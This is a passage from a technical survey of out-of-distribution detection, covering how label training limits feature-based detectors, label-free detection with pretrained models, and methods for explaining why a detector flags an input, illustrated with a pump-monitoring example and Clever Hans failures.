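Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. But when they used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs, the AUROC was only 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The network only had to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and fur or four legs may be enough for that.

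Using the classifier's confidence instead of a distance may not help. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

Li and colleagues measured how much the features themselves limit detection by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. They call 1 minus its AUROC the irreducible error, meaning the error that no feature-based score could remove. Across twelve models, this error fell only slowly with scale on photographs of classes outside ImageNet. The largest model, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5%. This limit applies only to linear classifiers, so a more flexible score might do somewhat better.

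Training on labels can also make a network worse at detecting images that are completely unlike the training data. Yang, Kar and colleagues studied datasets whose images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Knowing that an image is a tissue slide doesn't help a network tell one class of slide from another, so training may discard that information. They prove that the network loses all of it, assuming minimal compression as well as a single domain.

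They tested this on eleven datasets, holding out a third of the classes in each and repeating the test with five splits. They compared networks trained on class labels with a small DINOv2 model used without further training. The table gives averages over ten of the datasets, and all its results for networks trained on labels come from a ResNet-50.

| Detector | AUROC, new classes in the same domain | AUROC, other domains |
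|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled DINOv2 features, kNN distance | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Labelled features, kNN distance | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Labelled classifier, highest class probability | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| DINOv2 filter, then kNN distance on labelled features | 75.8% | 99.2% |

The networks trained with labels recognised new classes more reliably than DINOv2, but DINOv2 was better at recognising images from other domains, which it did almost perfectly. One network trained with labels on slides of colon tissue missed 53% of images from other domains, averaged over eight datasets, when it used the highest class probability. The paper's abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits, but its detailed results show 38% for digits.

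The results don't support complete collapse, since an AUROC of 91.1% means the labelled features still contained a lot of information about the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues also note that they didn't measure mutual information directly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) makes a more cautious argument about the same problem, describing its theoretical results as upper bounds that show when standard scores fail. It predicts much less collapse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because their classes come from many visual domains, so features that identify a domain also help identify a class. Tests on those datasets may therefore miss the problem.

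The combined detector in the last row of the table first flags images that lie far from the training data in DINOv2's features, then applies the labelled detector to the rest. The filter's threshold accepts 99% of the training images, so it adds about one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. The filter works poorly if the training data contain strange images. In a dataset of rocks, which the researchers excluded from the averages, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that the combined detector accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

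### When detection without labels is still useful

Larger pretrained models have made label-free detection much better at near OOD. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single mean and covariance to unlabelled features from DINOv3, a newer model in the same family as DINOv2, and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. They didn't train DINOv3 any further. SSB-hard and NINCO are two sets of near OOD images for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

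| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against SSB-hard | ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The choice of detector mattered less as the models grew. On the two ImageNet tests, the average performance gap between the Mahalanobis distance and a more complicated local score fell from 9.3 percentage points with the small model to 0.5 with the large one. The Mahalanobis distance also improved on text. On the assistant requests in CLINC150, it scored 79.1% with features from BERT, an older language model, and 90.3% with features from the newer Qwen3-4B.

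These results weaken the case that good near-OOD detection needs labels, but they don't refute label blindness. Barkley and colleagues didn't hold out expressions, car models or kinds of food, and they note that harder shifts have yet to be tested. The small DINOv2 model scored 65.1% on new classes in the same domain, which shows that broad pretraining doesn't always provide the right features, although a larger or newer model might do better.

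How much label blindness matters also depends on whether adjacent inputs will occur. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that any finite random training set has some chance of missing a class, though that chance can be very small. A random sample of 50,000 inputs has about a 0.7% chance of missing a class that makes up one in 10,000. Their more practical concern is that real data aren't a random sample over time. A collection of medical images made today can't include a disease that appears next year, and that disease may look much like the ones already in the data.

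They accept that label-free detection is useful where such inputs are unlikely or harmless. No new types of Second World War aircraft will appear, for example, so a complete collection of them carries little risk of this kind. If a medical system only has to report whether any disease is present, treating a new disease as familiar may do no harm. Label-free detectors can also work well when the engineer expects only near or far OOD inputs, or when the learning task depends on the same features as the labels.

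An engineer who is unsure whether the features suit the task could test them by labelling a few hundred images. Holding out some of the labelled classes would show whether the detector can recognise new classes. If it can't, a classifier trained on the same features would show whether they contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. Yang, Yu and Desell recommend research on detectors that learn from very few labels, but how many labels would be enough to detect adjacent inputs is still an open question.

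## What a flagged input can be explained by

Someone usually has to decide what to do about a flagged input, and knowing why the detector flagged it would help. For example, a blurred road sign may mean that the camera needs cleaning, while a foreign one may mean that the car has left the region its engineers planned for. Hodge and colleagues claim that unsupervised algorithms are explainable, and so useful in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe). They make this claim in half a sentence, next to warnings that these algorithms often scale poorly and make assumptions that may be false.

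For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. An engineer can state the rule that the detector follows.
2. The engineer can show the reason for any particular alarm.
3. The person who receives the alarm can understand that reason.
4. The reason is the true one.

The reason given for flagging an input may be true only in the sense that it produced the score, or it may also be what is wrong with the input.

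### Reasons from examples, groups and distances

The simpler methods make it easy to state the rule and show why an input was flagged. In the twelve-point example, the reason for each alarm fits in a sentence.

| Method | Reason for one alarm |
|---|---|
| Nearest of three centres | 5.5 is 3.5 from the loose group's centre, and no member of that group is more than 2 from it |
| kNN distance, k = 3 | The closest training values to 5.5 are 4, 3 and 2, and the third of these is 3.5 away |
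| Mixture of three Gaussians | 11.0 is 5.7 standard deviations from the mean of the tight group, the nearest one |
| LOF, k = 2 | 11.0 is about 0.65 from its neighbours, which are only about 0.15 from theirs |
| Small-cluster rule | 20.1 belongs with 20.0 and 20.2, a group of only two |

Anyone can check these explanations against the data. The kNN explanation also identifies particular training inputs, so an engineer can look up when and where they were recorded. The small-cluster explanation is the least helpful because it shows only that the group is rare.

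A simple rule can still have settings that are hard to justify. In CBLOF, for example, α decides whether the pair is treated as a small cluster, and an assessor can find its value in the documentation without learning why it was chosen.

### One alarm written out

Suppose a water company monitors a pump by its motor current, its flow and the temperature of a bearing. The pump runs at either low or high speed, and k-means has found one group of training readings for each. The detector divides each variable by its standard deviation within the groups, then measures the distance to the nearest centre. It flags this reading:

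| Variable | Reading | High-speed average | Standard deviation | Deviations from average | Share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 42 A | 40 A | 2 A | +1 | 9% |
| Flow | 53 l/s | 50 l/s | 3 l/s | +1 | 9% |
| Bearing temperature | 72 °C | 60 °C | 4 °C | +3 | 82% |

The squared distance is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, so each variable's share is its own term divided by 11. A full explanation could read:

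> This reading is closest to the high-speed group, which contains 1,200 of the 2,000 training readings. Its distance from the centre of that group is 3.3, while 95% of held-out high-speed readings are within 3.0. Bearing temperature accounts for 82% of the squared distance. The closest training reading, at 42 A, 52 l/s and 69 °C, was taken on the hottest afternoon of last summer. At the same current and flow, a temperature below about 70.5 °C would not have raised an alarm.

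An operator can understand this explanation and act on it. It also gives the true reason for the alarm, because the detector added up these shares and compared the sum with its threshold. But it doesn't identify the cause of the high temperature, which could be a worn bearing, another hot afternoon or a failing thermometer. The reading from last summer makes the weather worth checking first.

### When no variable is unusual on its own

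The next reading is 43 A, 45.5 l/s and 60 °C. Current is 1.5 standard deviations above average, flow is 1.5 below, and temperature is exactly average, so the distance is 2.1 and the detector accepts the reading. But the motor works harder when it moves more water, so current and flow may be correlated within the high-speed group. If that correlation is 0.9, a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance scores the reading at 6.7 and flags it, as with the tall, narrow road sign.

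The alarm comes from the combination of flow and current, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. At a flow of 45.5 l/s, the current expected from the training data is about 37.3 A, with a standard deviation of 0.9 A, which is smaller than the standard deviation of current across all flows. The actual current is 6.5 of these smaller standard deviations too high. Whichever variable we account for first contributes 5% of the squared distance, and the other contributes 95%.

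A common formula avoids choosing an order by giving variable j the amount

(xⱼ − μⱼ) · [Σ⁻¹(x − μ)]ⱼ

These amounts add up to the squared distance, and here current and flow each contribute half. But some amounts can be negative. For a reading with current two standard deviations above average and flow one above, current contributes 157% of the squared distance and flow contributes −57%. These numbers are correct, but an operator would learn more from a sentence such as "the current is 5.7 A too high for this flow". An engineer can write such sentences in advance for each pair of variables when there are only three, but when there are hundreds, somebody has to find the right combination first.

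### Features without names

When the detector scores a neural network's feature vectors, a program can also calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the distance. It might report that coordinate 713 contributed the most, but nobody named that coordinate or decided what it should measure. In a vector of 2,048 numbers, the average coordinate contributes only about 0.05% of the squared distance, so even the top ten together might leave most of it unexplained.

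Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, call such dimensions "completely meaningless to a human" and propose showing examples instead. In their method, a training input is an exemplar for every input within distance ε of it, and the algorithm looks for clusters together with a small set of exemplars that covers them. One cluster contains photographs of Jacques Chirac, who looked very different as French prime minister in his forties than as president after sixty. A few photographs from different periods show that range, which a single average face would not.

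Finding the smallest set of exemplars is computationally intractable, even for one cluster of points on a plane, so the researchers use approximations. One version limits the number of exemplars, and they suggest that the inputs left uncovered may be anomalies. On the twelve training values, with ε = 2 and a limit of two exemplars, the values 2 and 10.2 cover both large groups and leave the pair uncovered. This version resembles the small-cluster rule and has the same difficulty with rare but legitimate groups.

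Training examples explain why a detector accepted an input better than why it flagged one. If the detector accepts a sign because it is close to five training photographs, a person can look at them and agree or disagree. If it flags a sign, the closest photographs are by definition not very close, and the person has to work out which of the visible differences mattered to the network. It may be one that a person would hardly notice.

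### Tracing a cluster assignment back to the input

To show which parts of an input mattered, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, rewrote k-means as a small neural network. If x belongs to cluster c, its advantage over a competing cluster k is

hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖²

The squared terms in x cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like one unit of a neural network. The evidence for cluster c is roughly the smallest hₖ, because the closest competitor is the hardest to rule out. The method then works backwards from this evidence, dividing each unit's value among the units that feed into it in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the pixels or words. If a deep network produced the features, the same procedure continues through its layers.

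On handwritten digits, with one cluster for each digit, the method assigned a 3 to its cluster largely because of two empty areas on the digit's left side, which would turn the 3 into an 8 if filled in. To check such explanations, the researchers replaced pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how fast the evidence for the cluster fell. It fell faster than with two other quick methods, but more slowly than with two methods that need more computation, which had an advantage because they used the same reference images as the test.

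On forum posts, the explanations are highlighted words. One cluster contained both a post about motorcycle specifications and an advertisement for a car rack that holds bikes, and the method highlighted "bike", "car" and some brand names in them. Kauffmann and colleagues regard this as a meaningful similarity, but a reader could also suspect that the model had failed to separate two meanings of "bike". A list of coordinates would not have shown these words.

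However, the method explains why an input belongs to one cluster rather than another, while an alarm needs an explanation of why the input is far from all of them. The two explanations can be very different. For the pump reading of 72 °C, suppose the low-speed centre is at 20 A, 25 l/s and 45 °C. If we split the difference between the squared distances to the two centres by variable, current accounts for 49% of the evidence for the high-speed group, flow for 35% and temperature for 15%. Temperature is the main reason for the alarm, but it is only minor evidence for the high-speed group.

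A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the result, as the 70.5 °C limit does for the pump. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) search for changes that would move an input into a chosen cluster. They favor candidates that change few features, stay close to the original and approach the target cluster. An existing search method gave candidates credit for reaching the target cluster but not for getting closer to it. Across six combinations of dataset and clustering algorithm, the existing method found an explanation in 57% to 100% of attempts, and a new version that works with any clustering algorithm found one in 67% to 100%.

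These tests started from members of the two largest clusters and searched for changes that would move them into the other one, so they don't show how well the method would explain an input that belongs to no cluster. The search also found many answers, from 73 to 931 on average depending on the dataset and method, so somebody has to choose which one to show. The second pump reading would look ordinary with a current of 37.3 A, or with a flow of 54 l/s, and an operator who saw only one of these might inspect the wrong part.

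### Rare paths through a network

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, use clusters to explain a network's decisions and to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They run training images through a trained network, record the activations at several layers, and apply k-means at each layer separately. They then assign a new image to its nearest cluster at each layer. If those clusters are numbered 2, 5 and 1, the image's path is 2→5→1, and a person can look at training images that followed the same path.

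One test used a network that had learned a shortcut. In 90% of its training images, cats had a red patch and dogs had a blue one. The network classified 96.5% of test images patched the same way correctly, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. The shortcut was visible in the paths, one of which contained 4,578 images, all but two with a blue patch, and another 4,572, all but five with a red one.

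An input's path through the clusters leaves out some of the information the network uses. For a network that recognises five hair types, a simple model given only the final layer's cluster matched 71% of the network's answers. Adding the earlier layers raised this to 81%, and using 15 clusters instead of five in the final layer raised it to about 90%. But more clusters mean more possible paths for a person to understand. Paths can also change when the answer doesn't. After small rotations, shifts and changes of size, only 77% of cluster assignments stayed the same, although 90% of the network's answers were still correct.

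To detect out-of-distribution inputs, the researchers count how often each path occurs in training and flag inputs whose paths are rare. The table shows AUROC, then FPR95, each averaged over seven out-of-distribution datasets. ODIN refines the highest class probability, and DkNN uses nearest neighbours at several layers.

| Training data | Highest class probability | ODIN | DkNN | Cluster Paths |
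|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 85%, 55% | 94%, 25% | 83%, 71% | 97%, 7% |
| House numbers | 96%, 21% | 89%, 55% | 95%, 38% | 97%, 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72%, 72% | 73%, 65% | 79%, 84% | 97%, 7% |

These are strong results, but the comparison isn't quite even. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using images from a large random collection that was also one of the seven foreign datasets. Two of the others were pure noise. Choosing the number this way gave the method some help from OOD examples, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap on CIFAR-10.

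A bigger problem for explanation is that the detector doesn't use the clusters that the researchers illustrated with images. It reduces each layer's activations to six statistics, such as maximum, variance and skewness, and fits a Gaussian mixture to those. If an input has unusually low density at some layer, the detector puts −1 in the path instead of a cluster number. An alarm could therefore mean that the third layer's activations had an odd combination of variance and skewness, which an engineer can verify but an operator can't use.

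Even with the image-based clusters, few training images illustrate a rare path, and none illustrate a path that never occurred in training. But the researchers compare paths that differ at only one layer, and the same comparison could show a reviewer where a flagged input left the usual path. Rarity may also be a weaker signal in larger networks. The researchers clustered four layers of a vision transformer and ran 150,000 ImageNet images through it. The images followed 28,712 different paths, and the 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. The remaining paths averaged fewer than three images each, so a detector that flagged such paths would reject many ordinary photographs. The researchers didn't test detection on this network.

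### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures. Researchers use his name for models that give correct answers based on the wrong features. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for this problem in detectors trained only on normal images. They used photographs of manufactured goods with each defect marked, so they could compare the marked pixels with those that contributed most to the score.

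On photographs of wood, kernel density estimation detected defective planks with an AUROC of 94.7%, but the cosine similarity between the pixels behind its score and the defective pixels was only about 32%. The defects were small perforations, while most of the score came from the stripes of the wood grain. The detector was usually right that a defective plank was unusual, but an inspector who used its explanation to find the defect would have looked in the wrong place.

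Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to the way distances become more alike in many dimensions. If every training image is about equally far from the new one, each gets nearly the same weight in the kernel estimate, and the score becomes approximately

‖x − x̄‖² + a constant

where x̄ is the average training image. The detector then responds to everything that differs from the average, including the position of the grain, which differs from plank to plank. More training data wouldn't correct this, because it comes from the structure of the method. A low overlap could also result from a poor explanation technique, but that is less likely here than for a deep network, since the kernel score depends on squared pixel differences that can be added up directly.

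A detector that flags inputs for the wrong reason may still test well until something changes. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) scored product photographs by their pixel distance from nearby training images. The detector's F1 scores were above 0.9 on five types of product. Most of each photograph's anomaly score came from the defect, but a noticeable part came from irrelevant background pixels. The researchers also split the anomaly scores by spatial frequency and found that this part came mainly from very fine detail.

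They then shrank the photographs with a different program, one that smooths them properly. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were better. The smoothing had removed fine detail, which lowered every score, so more defects fell below the threshold. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses a neural network's features, also got noticeably worse. Before the change, the explanation had revealed a weakness that accuracy on the original test images did not show.

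Learned features can make the nearest training example misleading too. Kauffmann and colleagues used a technique that shows which parts of two images make their feature vectors similar. A medical version of CLIP placed X-rays of COVID patients close together because of text printed on the images. CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR matched them by the trucks. All the models they examined that were trained without labels matched pictures of people holding fish by the people, not the fish. A reviewer who saw two such pictures side by side would naturally assume the fish made them similar.

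### Whether explanations help people judge alarms

None of these papers tested whether an explanation helps a person decide correctly about an alarm. Spagnol and colleagues name the lack of a user study as a limitation. Kroeger and Bindschaedler inspected and judged their path images themselves. Davidson and colleagues rely on psychology experiments about how people learn concepts from examples, which is a different task from deciding whether an unfamiliar input is harmless.

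There is some reason to doubt that explanations help reviewers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler cite a 2020 paper by Carton, Mei and Resnick titled *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. It concerns a comment classifier rather than an out-of-distribution detector, but the reviewer's job is similar, since in both cases a person has to notice when the machine is wrong. A clear explanation could even do harm if it makes a false alarm more convincing.

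An engineer who wants to use explanations as evidence in a safety case could test whether they help reviewers. Reviewers would judge a mixture of correct and false alarms, with explanations attached to a random half. The engineer would then compare how many foreign inputs they dismissed, and how many ordinary ones they rejected, with and without explanations. The mixture should match what reviewers will meet in service. In the earlier example, where one input in a thousand was foreign, only about one alarm in 63 was correct, and a reviewer who has just dismissed sixty false alarms may not read the next explanation carefully.
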